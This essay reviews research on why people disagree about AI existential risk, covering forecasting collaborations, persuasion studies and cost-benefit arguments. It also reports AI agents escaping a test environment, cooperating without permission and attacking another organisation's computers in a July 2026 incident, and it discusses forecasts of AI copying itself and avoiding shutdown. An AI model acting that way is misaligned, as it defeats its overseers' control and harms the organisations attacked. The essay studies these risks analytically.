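In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why people disagree about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must state each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were worried about AI, and the institute found them through the funder, Open Philanthropy, and the wider effective altruism community. The two groups debated online and in video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

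The concerned group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The debate accounted for little of this small change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause, since both groups could summarise the other's arguments well. They also largely agreed that AI would become powerful. Sceptics put the chance that AI would surpass human thinking in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100 at 90 percent, and the concerned group put it at 88 percent. The difficulty of killing the last few survivors explains only part of the gap. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within five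 years, the median forecast was 32 percent in the concerned group and 1 percent among sceptics.

The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. But the groups gave similar chances, 40 and 30 percent, to a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years. These included a halving of the population and widespread misery as well as extinction. A sceptic who expects four centuries of gradual change can also expect people to notice and fix problems.

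The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the two groups also trusted different kinds of reasoning. Sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many species that died out after humans arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader suggested that they had no choice, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has no precedent to cite. Another answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. Both points are reasonable, but only the second helps in judging how far to trust such an argument.

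The participants looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One was a finding by METR or a similar evaluator that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic said this would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 percent, so they would still think a catastrophe very unlikely. For a typical pair of opponents, Rosenberg and colleagues expected that learning whether this had happened would close only about 5 percent of the gap between their estimates.

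Each group thought it would learn most if people like its own members changed their minds. For sceptics these were superforecasters, and for the concerned group they were alignment researchers. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would lower theirs from 25 percent to 6 percent, but the typical sceptic wouldn't change theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people assume that trusted peers would change their minds only for a good reason. That assumption is sensible for one person, but if everyone in a group waits for the others, the group may be slow to respond to evidence that all of them can see.

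The institute chose only 22 people, and deliberately chose people who disagreed, so the results may not hold for people in general. But people also fail to converge on subjects other than AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations on other subjects. About 34 percent said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24 percent said that nobody had, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

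### Causes and forecasts

People could also disagree because they value different things. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for such differences in what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI since 2018. They used three language models to break the guests' arguments into premises and sort these into facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and value judgments. Then they compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk in more than 9,000 pairs.

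Most of the underlying disagreements were about causes (40 percent) or forecasts (26 percent), and only 11 percent were about values. Facts made up 39 percent of the premises but 19 percent of the disagreements, so guests often talked about facts and seldom contradicted each other on them.

The disagreement between Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy is typical. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable, and they could agree about every existing AI system, but they expect different things from future ones. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and thinks that good AI systems will counter bad ones. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and points out that nobody gets a second chance after extinction.

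Guests on a technology podcast may have more values in common than members of the public do. The models also had to infer many premises that speakers left unstated, including over 40 percent of the value judgments, so wrong inferences could have hidden a disagreement about values. Two people checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers. The broad finding matches that of the institute's collaboration, where opponents had weeks to bring out hidden disagreements about values. Koçak and colleagues argue that research can narrow disagreements about causes, and that forecasts can change as evidence comes in. For superintelligence, however, much of the decisive evidence might arrive only after someone had built it.

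### What accepting the hypothesis may cost

Someone who comes to believe that technology could end humanity may have to reconsider many other beliefs, such as that greater knowledge nearly always makes life better, that institutions fix problems in time, or that the people who build a technology are the best judges of its dangers. If they work in science or technology, they may also have to ask whether their own work does harm.

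Nielsen worked mainly on AI from 2011 to 2015 and wrote an introductory book about neural networks. As his doubts about AI grew, he considered changing careers, campaigning against AI and taking the book offline. He decided that these steps would be hasty, and describes the conflict as "sometimes gut-wrenching" because science was part of his identity. He had earlier changed his mind in the opposite direction, from pessimism to distrust of it. As a teenager he expected a nuclear war, but in his twenties he noticed that many of the predictions that had frightened him had not come true.

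Some reluctance to revise so much is reasonable. Confidence that institutions usually cope with new technology rests on thousands of cases, and a claim that conflicts with a well-supported belief deserves a lower prior probability. But people can easily treat the personal consequences of accepting a claim as evidence against it. A textbook author might, for example, doubt that AI is dangerous because he would otherwise have to withdraw his book, which has no bearing on the size of the danger.

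People may also overestimate how many of their beliefs they would have to give up to accept a claim about risk. Someone can put the risk from engineered pathogens at 1 percent and still believe that most technology is good and most regulators are competent. A person who thinks they must choose between faith in progress and expecting doom may reject even modest claims about risk.

### Physicists and economists

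Nielsen suspects that professional training also shapes people's priors, particularly about whether a recipe for ruin exists. He suggests that experts acquire "bundles of intuition" over thousands of hours, and that these vary from field to field. Physicists and chemists have seen how much power can be hidden in ordinary-looking matter. He thinks economists have little feeling for this, just as physicists often have poor intuitions about scarcity. He thinks this gap may be why many economists find existential risk unconvincing.

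Nielsen offers this as a suspicion, based mostly on his own conversations. In a long email exchange with an acquaintance he greatly respects, he found that they had completely different intuitions about how dangerous undiscovered technologies might be. He attributes the difference to their backgrounds, but it could have many other causes.

Another of Nielsen's anecdotes suggests that physicists don't all share the same intuitions. He once asked on Twitter what would happen if a single electron hit the Earth at an energy trillions upon trillions of times higher than any physicists can produce. He was surprised that even the few people with relevant expertise disagreed. A good answer may need a theory of quantum gravity, which nobody has, so their training could only partly help them.

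Even if physicists do worry more than economists, their training may not be the cause, since people who enjoy imagining hidden possibilities may be more likely to study physics. Researchers could test this better by asking students in both fields about recipes for ruin, without mentioning AI, at the start and end of their training. Even a clear effect of training wouldn't show whose intuitions were better. Physicists know more about what matter can do, but economists may know more about what people can afford to build and how they respond to danger. Nielsen himself thinks it reasonable to demand a detailed argument instead of "intuition from a subculture".

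### Three persuasion paradoxes

Nielsen believes the arguments about superintelligence are weak on both sides because the subject is unusually hard to argue about. He gives three reasons, which he calls persuasion paradoxes.

**Publishing a detailed path to extinction may help cause it.** The most direct way to show that a cheap weapon could destroy the world would be to publish working instructions for one. Even a hint can be risky. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee about a bomb "so simple that I just don't want to describe it". After McPhee published the remark, at least two people worked out plausible designs for home-made nuclear weapons. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because the fissile material is so hard to get.

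The risk of misuse is a good reason not to publish a recipe, but a small group of trusted people can still examine one. When Szilard and Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, they explained which materials could sustain a chain reaction and why. The need for secrecy also varies with the danger. Instructions for making a pathogen could help a terrorist, but an explanation of how an AI system might come to deceive its makers would do little to help one. People who fear loss of control therefore have less excuse for leaving out the details than people who fear misuse.

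A convincing warning may prevent what it predicts, which can make it look like a false alarm. If someone in the early 1940s had shown that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, governments would have been much less likely to build one. Similarly, fear of climate change has helped renewable energy grow by about 15 percent a year, several times as fast as fossil fuels.

Researchers can often check whether a danger was real even if people averted it. Scientists had measured the loss of ozone before governments phased out the chemicals responsible. People can claim that their warnings prevented a disaster only if others changed course. Companies have kept building more capable AI systems despite years of warnings. If they continue for another fifty years without serious precautions, and nothing terrible happens, people who predicted early extinction won't be able to say that their warnings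 prevented it.

**A path that humans can describe does not need superhuman intelligence.** A novel about a genius contains only the clever ideas its author could think of, and forecasts about superintelligence have the same limitation. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge called this limitation "an opaque wall across the future".

Nielsen points out that we can still know something about what a superintelligence could do. It would have to obey the laws of physics, and it would have to observe many facts about the human body, since nobody could deduce them from pure theory. So a sceptic can fairly ask where a machine would get its materials, how long its experiments would take and how it would reach people on remote islands. A path to catastrophe that needs only human-level skill would also be useful evidence, because many copies of an AI system might follow a plan that a few criminals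 lack the time or patience to carry out.

### Can anything count against the hypothesis?

Together, the paradoxes can excuse the lack of a detailed path, warnings that fail to come true, and vagueness about what a superintelligence would do. It is fair to ask whether they make the hypothesis unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation could count against it.

Some versions of the claim that technology poses an existential risk are harder to test than others. "A recipe for ruin exists somewhere in nature" is close to unfalsifiable, because no search could ever be complete. "AI will kill everyone by 2036" is easy to refute, but only after ten years. Claims about how AI systems behave fall between these two, and some people who fear AI have said what evidence would reassure them. In the institute's collaboration, the median concerned participant said that a theoretical solution to the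 alignment problem, accepted by most people who had thought about it carefully, would lower their estimate of the risk from 25 to 2 percent. They would also worry less if evaluators had still not found dangerous abilities such as self-copying by 2030.

The first of these tests may not satisfy sceptics, because a panel chosen by the concerned group would judge whether the alignment problem had been solved. The median sceptic also thought that a solution would not change their own estimate. Evidence that one side regards as decisive can therefore fail to persuade the other, though the concerned group's claims can at least be tested against evidence.

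Nielsen thinks research on superintelligence is still at the stage of simple models, as climate science was in the early twentieth century. At that time, Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström disagreed about whether carbon dioxide from human activity could warm the planet, because they trusted different simple models. Researchers began to develop satisfactory models in the 1950s and 1960s, and the modern consensus formed in the 1980s and 1990s. Satisfactory models of superintelligence may be harder to develop, because a superintelligence, unlike carbon dioxide, could invent new ways to behave.

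### Persuading newcomers

People who have studied the subject for years seldom change their minds, but newcomers sometimes do. In March 2026 Soares gave a short talk at Harvard about *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then led about 50 minutes of discussion and questions and raised objections. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's views before and after the event.

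About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if its developers went largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, but the average rose by only about 6 percentage points, and 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine became more worried and none became less worried. Of ten self-described experts, two became less worried and none became more worried.

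This audience was not typical. Its median estimate was around 50 percent before Soares spoke. The median among AI researchers surveyed in 2023 was 5 percent, though their question didn't include the condition about unimpeded development. People who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title are probably worried already. Some may have felt they ought to agree with Soares, who also co-wrote the study. The study had no control group, and Kestin and Soares don't report whether the effect lasted.

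An older experiment by Scott Alexander did have a control group and a follow-up. He assigned about 3,000 readers of his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, to one of five essays according to the last digit of their birth dates (*AI Persuasion Experiment Results*). Four essays were about the danger from AI, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether the universe is a simulation. Readers' concern rose by an average of half a point on a ten-point scale, and about two-thirds of the effect remained a month later. The four essays on AI were about equally persuasive. Unlike at Harvard, people who knew little about the subject didn't change their minds much more than the others. These readers were also self-selected, and many could probably tell which answer the essay was meant to encourage.

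Both results show that arguments for the hypothesis can shift some people's views slightly, but not that the arguments are sound, since a persuasive sceptic might have moved the same people the other way. At Harvard, the newcomers also gained the most confidence in their own answers, after only about an hour.

### Explaining the other side's beliefs

Each side also has psychological explanations for the other's error. People who fear AI often say that sceptics reject the hypothesis because it is strange. Nielsen grants that it is usually wise to ignore wild-sounding scenarios, but notes that French aristocrats in the 1780s couldn't imagine that their king would soon be beheaded. The subject is also unpleasant. Gowers admitted to avoiding it, and a reader of Slate Star Codex recalled a school friend who became a climate sceptic because he found climate change too frightening.

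Another explanation is that people are insensitive to scale. In an experiment from the early 1990s, the economist William Desvousges and his colleagues asked people how much they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. If people respond to human deaths in the same way, the end of humanity may feel little worse than an ordinary disaster. This could explain why someone cares too little about extinction, but not why they think it is unlikely. Insensitivity to numbers can also make people worry too much, if a chance of one in a million feels much the same as one in a hundred.

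Sceptics explain belief in the risk partly by the long-standing appeal of stories about the end of the world, which give an important role to anyone who sees the danger coming. One reader discussing the institute's collaboration observed that if AI safety researchers are right, they may be among the most important people in history, which gives them a reason to want to be right. The superforecasters had much less to lose by admitting a mistake. Nielsen, who does worry about AI, thinks that rogue machines get too much attention partly because they are dramatic.

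Both sides also accuse each other of self-interest. Several people have told Nielsen that Geoffrey Hinton warns about AI to get rich and famous from speeches. Nielsen finds this hard to believe, since Hinton could have made far more by staying in the industry. He doesn't think greed explains the sceptics' views either, because they want to stay alive as much as anyone. But he thinks that money and status can influence people's sincere opinions, and that AI's benefits will make worried people look wrong for some time.

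Personality may also play a part. In the collaboration, sceptics met more deadlines and spent longer on each question, and the Forecasting Research Institute suggests they may be more conscientious. Some early readers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. Either trait might help a forecaster in some cases and mislead them in others.

None of these explanations shows who is right. A man may avoid a medical test because he is afraid of cancer, but his fear doesn't show whether he has it. Both sides have motives for their beliefs, so if a motive were enough to refute a belief, both would be wrong. But they can't both be wrong about whether the risk is above 1 percent. Motives matter more to people who can't judge the arguments and have to rely on others' opinions. They have good reason to give extra weight to those who speak against their own interests.

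### Mirror bacteria

Some experts did change their minds about a speculative danger in biology. Until recently, scientists were working on basic components of mirror life, mainly out of curiosity. In 2024 many of them gave up that work and joined other researchers in a *Science* article warning that immune systems might not stop mirror bacteria. A technical report of about 300 pages accompanied the article.

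No mirror bacterium exists, so the warning about them was as speculative as many warnings about AI. But researchers could examine it one step at a time, without having to predict the plans of something more intelligent than themselves. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules, and biologists can test in the laboratory how well immune systems recognise mirror-image molecules. They can also study what a mirror bacterium could eat.

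Scientists still disagree about the danger of mirror bacteria, despite the warning. A mirror bacterium might starve, because many natural nutrients have the wrong handedness for it. People who take the danger seriously reply that some nutrients have no handedness, and that a photosynthetic mirror organism could make its own food. Scientists also disagree about how much research to restrict. Mirror-image molecules might make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and a living mirror cell is still a long way off, so someone can accept that nobody should build the organism and still oppose limits on research into its parts.

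The mirror life case shows that experts don't reject every frightening idea that conflicts with their work. It is weaker evidence that the danger is real, since nobody can safely run the decisive experiment. The comparison with AI is also limited because mirror life had no large industry behind it. The scientists lost a research goal, whereas a company that stopped building advanced AI might lose most of its value.

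### The AI agents of July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed people on both sides that AI agents could get out of a test environment, cooperate without permission and attack another organisation's computers. Anyone who had thought this impossible should have changed their mind.

But the break-in didn't show that AI agents want to harm people, that they could survive a determined effort to shut them down, or that they could kill anyone, let alone everyone. The median sceptic in the 2023 collaboration had said their estimate would rise to 1.3 percent if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events. Nobody died in the break-in, so it is much weaker evidence than that.

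Suppose two people think the incident was three times as likely if AI will cause an existential catastrophe as if it won't. If one had put the probability of catastrophe at 20 percent, the concerned group's final median, and the other at the sceptics' 0.12 percent, they should raise their estimates to about 43 percent and 0.36 percent. A factor of three may be too high, because capable agents might occasionally break out of tests even in a world where people always regain control. Someone who had expected such incidents all along would have little reason to change their estimate.

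Both sides can easily say that a failure to contain an AI fits their view. People who fear AI can point to the failure itself, and sceptics can point out that investigators found out what had happened and published it. Forecasts are harder to reinterpret. In 2023 the median sceptic gave a 1 percent chance that, by the end of 2030, an evaluator would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If that happens, a person who held the sceptics' median views should raise their estimate of existential risk from AI from 0.1 to 1 percent. If it doesn't, they should lower it only to about 0.09 percent, because they already thought the finding unlikely.

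## Whether a small or uncertain probability is enough to act on

A person can think extinction very unlikely and still want governments to spend money on preventing it. In Tsimerman's case for working on AI safety, reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves about 8 million lives in expectation. This calculation leaves out future generations, so it doesn't depend on longtermism. It assumes only that a reduction of that size is possible at a reasonable cost.

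### Counting only people now alive

American agencies judge safety rules by the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $7 million to save one life in expectation. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this method to catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. They combine Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics with his 5 percent estimate for full-scale nuclear war, and get a risk of about 17 percent over a century, or 1.85 percent over a decade. The average American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

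Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year programme that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80 percent of the benefit would go to Americans alive today.

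The least certain number is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by saying that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of the ways the decade might go, which mostly restates the claim. On their cautious figures, the programme breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. If the risk for the decade is 1.85 percent, the programme has to remove only about a thirtieth of it. If the risk is 0.05 percent, removing all of it would not be enough. A sceptic with a low estimate of the risk can therefore accept the method and reject the programme as a whole.

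The economist Charles Jones also leaves out future generations in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He notes that the United States gave up about 4 percent of a year's output during Covid, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000, more than a year's output per person. Jones concludes that spending at least 1 percent of national output a year to reduce the risk from AI is justified in most of the scenarios he considers. The average justified spending across his simulations is above 8 percent.

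These spending figures look too high on Jones's own assumptions. In the baseline case of his March 2025 draft, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for ten years, or about $134,000 per person. Yet he assumes that even unlimited spending would remove only half of a 1 percent risk, which is worth $50,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million. The formula seems to count the value of life in years of consumption but income in ten-year periods. Spending 1 percent of output for ten years would cost about $8,500 per person, so it would be worthwhile if it removed at least 8.5 percent of a 1 percent risk. Jones's baseline assumption about effectiveness implies that it would remove only about 3 percent, but that assumption is a guess, because nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk.

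*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Growiec and Prettner, reports that society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of its consumption every year to avoid even a 1 percent risk. That is what it would be worth to eliminate the risk entirely, which nobody knows how to do.

### Faster science and new dangers

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, asks whether a philanthropist should speed up science if doing so would also let small groups engineer pandemics sooner. He estimates that a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. He uses forecasts from the 2022 tournament to estimate the dangers.

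Clancy finds that if engineered pandemics never end civilisation, faster science is worthwhile unless they kill more than about 0.13 to 0.16 percent of humanity each year. The experts' forecasts imply about 0.04 percent and the superforecasters' about 0.002 percent, so faster science is worthwhile by either group's forecasts.

The answer changes when the risk of extinction is included. The experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 4,375 once the new weapons are available, and the superforecasters' imply 1 in 625,000. On the experts' figure, slower science is better if the long-run future is worth more than roughly 100 to 500 years of the world's present welfare, while on the superforecasters' figure the threshold is roughly 20,000 to 90,000 years. Someone who thinks the future is worth 1,000 years would therefore slow science if she trusted the experts and speed it up if she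 trusted the superforecasters.

Clancy mostly trusts the superforecasters, partly because the forecasters who worried most about AI also gave a higher chance of a natural catastrophe such as an asteroid impact (0.14 percent, against 0.01 percent among the least worried). AI has no bearing on asteroids, so he suspects they are pessimistic in general. He gives the experts a 25 percent chance of being right. If they are right, he sees a 50 percent chance that slowing science could still delay the danger, and a 50 percent chance that faster science wouldn't help end it sooner. Multiplying these gives about a 6 percent chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk.

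He then declines to multiply the 6 percent by the value of the future, because he distrusts models so far from historical experience. He recommends funding faster science and safety as separate goals. That is sensible for most research, but if the far future is valuable enough, a 6 percent chance of losing it could outweigh everything else in his calculation.

### What the far future adds

Many longtermists argue that extinction would prevent so many future lives that even a tiny reduction in the risk is worth more than almost anything else. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, shows that this argument gets weaker, not stronger, if the risk is high. He starts from a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future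 is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

With a risk of 20 percent per century, the future is worth 4v. With a risk of 0.1 percent, it is worth 999v.

Now suppose somebody reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves all later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the later ones, which add up to v/r. The gain is therefore

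fr × v/r = fv

If every century has the same value, v, and carries the same existential risk, the value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Cutting it by a tenth is worth 0.1v whether it falls from 20 to 18 percent or from 2 to 1.8 percent. A higher risk leaves more to remove, but it also means that humanity probably won't last long afterwards. Even removing this century's risk completely is worth only v.

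Under other assumptions, pessimism about the risk does more to weaken the case for reducing it. Let v be the value of a century of human life. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 0.5v if the risk is 2 percent, but only 0.05v if it is 20 percent. If the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, cutting the risk by a tenth is worth 5v if the risk is 2 percent, but only 0.5v if it is 20 percent. In *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad concludes that people who warn of high risk to show that prevention has astronomical value may have been strengthening their opponents' case. The case for protecting people now alive isn't weakened, since a tenth of the value of a century of human life is still a great deal.

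Thorstad's result depends on the risk staying the same forever. According to the time of perils hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. Suppose the perilous period lasts N centuries, including this one, and the safe future after it is worth S. Reducing this century's risk by f is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N − 1) × S

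The first term is the gain during the perilous period, which is never more than v. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety, multiplied by what safety is worth. With r at 20 percent and f at 10 percent, the formula gives these values.

| Length of the perilous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.01% per century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2v | 200v |
| 5 centuries | 0.9v | 82v |
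| 20 centuries | 0.13v | 3v |

The far future dominates only if the danger passes soon and the later risk is very low. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is probably false.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a post replying to Thorstad, gives some reasons to expect the risk to fall. The arrival of superintelligence may be a one-time danger, unlike nuclear war, which remains a danger as long as the weapons exist. A friendly superintelligence might also suppress other dangers, and settlements in space might survive a disaster on Earth. The post puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10 percent. When asked in the comments why it wasn't 0.5 or 50 percent, the author said the figure was a subjective judgment.

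The post also objects to assuming a single known rate. An official British review of climate economics used an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year, which implies less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. If a rate ten times lower is equally plausible, the chance is about 18 percent. This makes the future more valuable, but Thorstad's basic result still holds. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1v at every constant rate, so it is worth the same to someone who doesn't know which rate is right. It is worth much more only if the risk falls after this century.

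### A 1 percent credence in a safe future

Chappell objects that the time of perils hypothesis can decide the matter even if it is probably false. His principle is to "rule high stakes in, not out". An expected value averages over every view a person takes seriously, so one view with enormous stakes can outweigh many with modest stakes.

Suppose again that the risk this century is 20 percent and a programme would cut it by a tenth, so the chance of survival rises by 2 percentage points. If someone has a 1 percent credence that survival leads to a future worth 10,000v, that possibility adds 1 percent × 2 percent × 10,000v, or 2v, to the value of the programme. The constant-risk model values the whole programme at 0.1v. A sceptic would need a credence of 1 in 2,000 to bring the contribution of the safe future down to that level, so it isn't enough to call the hypothesis unlikely or the arguments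 for it inconclusive.

In a December 2025 essay, Thorstad criticized longtermists for giving implausible claims a probability such as 1 percent without offering new evidence, a move he called the "nontrivial probability gambit". He argues that anyone can invent high-stakes possibilities. His example is a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever, and he gives it a probability below 1 in 10^100. The versions of the time of perils that produce the largest values combine the strong claims that the risk is now 10 to 20 percent per century, that it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and that it will then stay low for a million or even a billion years. Thorstad also warns against repeating the gambit, since needing 1 percent credences in three separate doubtful claims divides the expected value by a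 million.

Chappell replied that he had been explaining how expected value works, and that the 1 percent was only an illustration. He thinks reasonable people can differ about what is implausible, and that Thorstad can't treat his own low prior as the default until someone persuades him otherwise. A reader added that the comparison with carols is unfair, because almost everyone wants the risk of extinction to fall and many people will work to reduce it, while nobody is working towards the carols.

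Thorstad and Chappell agree about the multiplication but dispute whether the credence should be 1 percent, 1 in 2,000 or something far smaller. There is almost no evidence about the risk of extinction a million years from now, so whatever number someone uses depends almost entirely on their prior. Thorstad thinks people who make a strong claim about the future have to justify it. Chappell thinks that being extremely confident the claim is false is also a strong claim.

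Whether a 1 percent credence is reasonable depends on the size of the promised future. A value of 10,000v requires the risk to fall to about 1 in 10,000 per century, which is roughly the extinction rate of a typical mammal species. It isn't absurd to give humanity a 1 percent chance of becoming that safe, though its technology would have to stay harmless for a million years. A future with 10^50 people requires much more than that, so a 1 percent credence in it would need much better support.

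A future worth 10,000v requires the risk to become very low quite soon, and a gradual decline is not enough. Suppose the risk falls to about 1 in 10 by the tenth century and 1 in 1,000 by the thousandth. Laplace's rule implies something similar, because each century of survival is evidence of safety. The expected length of the future then has no upper limit, but it grows so slowly that it comes to only about 16 centuries over a billion years.

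### Muggers and devils

Chappell's principle sounds dangerous because it seems to leave people open to Pascal's mugging. In this thought experiment, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises that tomorrow he will use magic to give a trillion trillion people long and happy lives. You think there is only a one in a trillion chance that he is telling the truth. That is still a trillion happy lives in expectation, so apparently you should hand over the wallet. If you think the chance is even smaller, he can promise more lives. The name refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it worth believing in God.

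Chappell answers Pascal's mugger by arguing that your credence in a promise should fall at least as fast as the promised reward grows, since anybody can name a bigger number. Another answer is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. The Marquis de Condorcet suggested about 1 in 100,000, the mathematician Émile Borel 1 in a million, and the philosopher Bradley Monton about 1 in 2 quadrillion.

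Refusing the mugger also has a drawback, however. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2020) imagine a dying woman who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 percent. She accepts, and he keeps offering swaps that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each swap looks like a good deal because it hardly changes the odds, but after 50,000 of them she has less than one chance in 10^21 of getting anything, and she dies shortly afterwards.

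Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to weigh small probabilities against large benefits has at least one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory allows someone to give up a certain benefit for a vanishingly small chance of a vast one. A timid theory at some point requires them to refuse a slightly greater risk, however much better the possible benefit. A theory can avoid both only by holding that a series of swaps could leave someone worse off even if each swap was an improvement. The natural defence of timidity is that there is a limit to how good any outcome can be, but many people who think every extra life matters equally can't accept such a limit.

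The paradox has little force at a probability of 1 percent. The woman's chance falls to 50 percent after about 690 swaps and to 1 percent after about 4,600, with more than 45,000 swaps remaining. A risk of 1 percent is a thousand times Condorcet's threshold and 20 trillion times Monton's. People routinely act on much smaller risks, such as when they wear a helmet to cycle 35 miles, a trip with about a 1 in a million chance of death. The case for protecting people now alive also doesn't depend on an astronomically large number, since it counts at most 8 billion lives.

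The probability that matters for a decision is the chance that the action makes a difference, which is usually much lower than the risk itself. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill suggest that spending $1 billion carefully has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. If averting it would save 8 billion people, the spending saves at least 80,000 lives in expectation, at most $12,500 each. A donor who gives $1,000 has about a 1 in 100 billion chance of averting the catastrophe, but she is contributing to a shared project, as a taxpayer contributes to a flood barrier. If the project is reasonable, it would be odd to call every contribution to it foolish, even if asking for one sounds like Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous benefit is used to justify handing over money.

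Pascal's mugging is a better comparison for arguments that need astronomical stakes. Multiplying the 1 in 100,000 chance by a 1 percent credence in each of lasting safety, a vast future population, and a moral theory that counts every future life equally gives 1 in 100 billion, even for the whole billion dollars. Borel would ignore a chance that small, though Monton would not. Somebody who relies on it needs a reply to Beckstead and Thomas, but somebody who wants to protect people now alive from a 1 percent risk doesn't.

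### If the hypothesis is false

Precautions have drawbacks even if the danger was never real, and the largest may be the delay of useful technology. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent risk of extinction for every year it runs. How long to run it depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Under a common assumption called log utility, it is best to run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a 1 in 3 chance of killing everyone. If extra money loses its value faster, the best choice is 4.5 years, with a gain of 57 percent and a 4 percent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, it is best never to run the AI under either assumption.

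Jones finds an important exception when AI also cures diseases. Its benefits then include saved lives as well as money, and people may reasonably accept a much larger risk. About 60 million people die every year. If a new technology would prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would result in 6 million more deaths, nearly as many as a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the risk of extinction would prevent. Most of those 6 million people would be old and would lose fewer years of life than the average victim of extinction. Even so, a long delay that reduces the risk only slightly could lead to more deaths than it prevents.

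Money spent on a false alarm also can't be spent on harms that are certainly real. Reducing the chance of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million lives in expectation, so Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost about $80,000 per life worldwide. That is cheap by the standards of American road safety, but by common estimates the best health charities save a life for several thousand dollars. A government that acts for its own citizens may still prefer the programme. A donor who cares equally about everyone might not, unless she gives weight to future generations or thinks the programme would work better than Shulman and Thornley assume.

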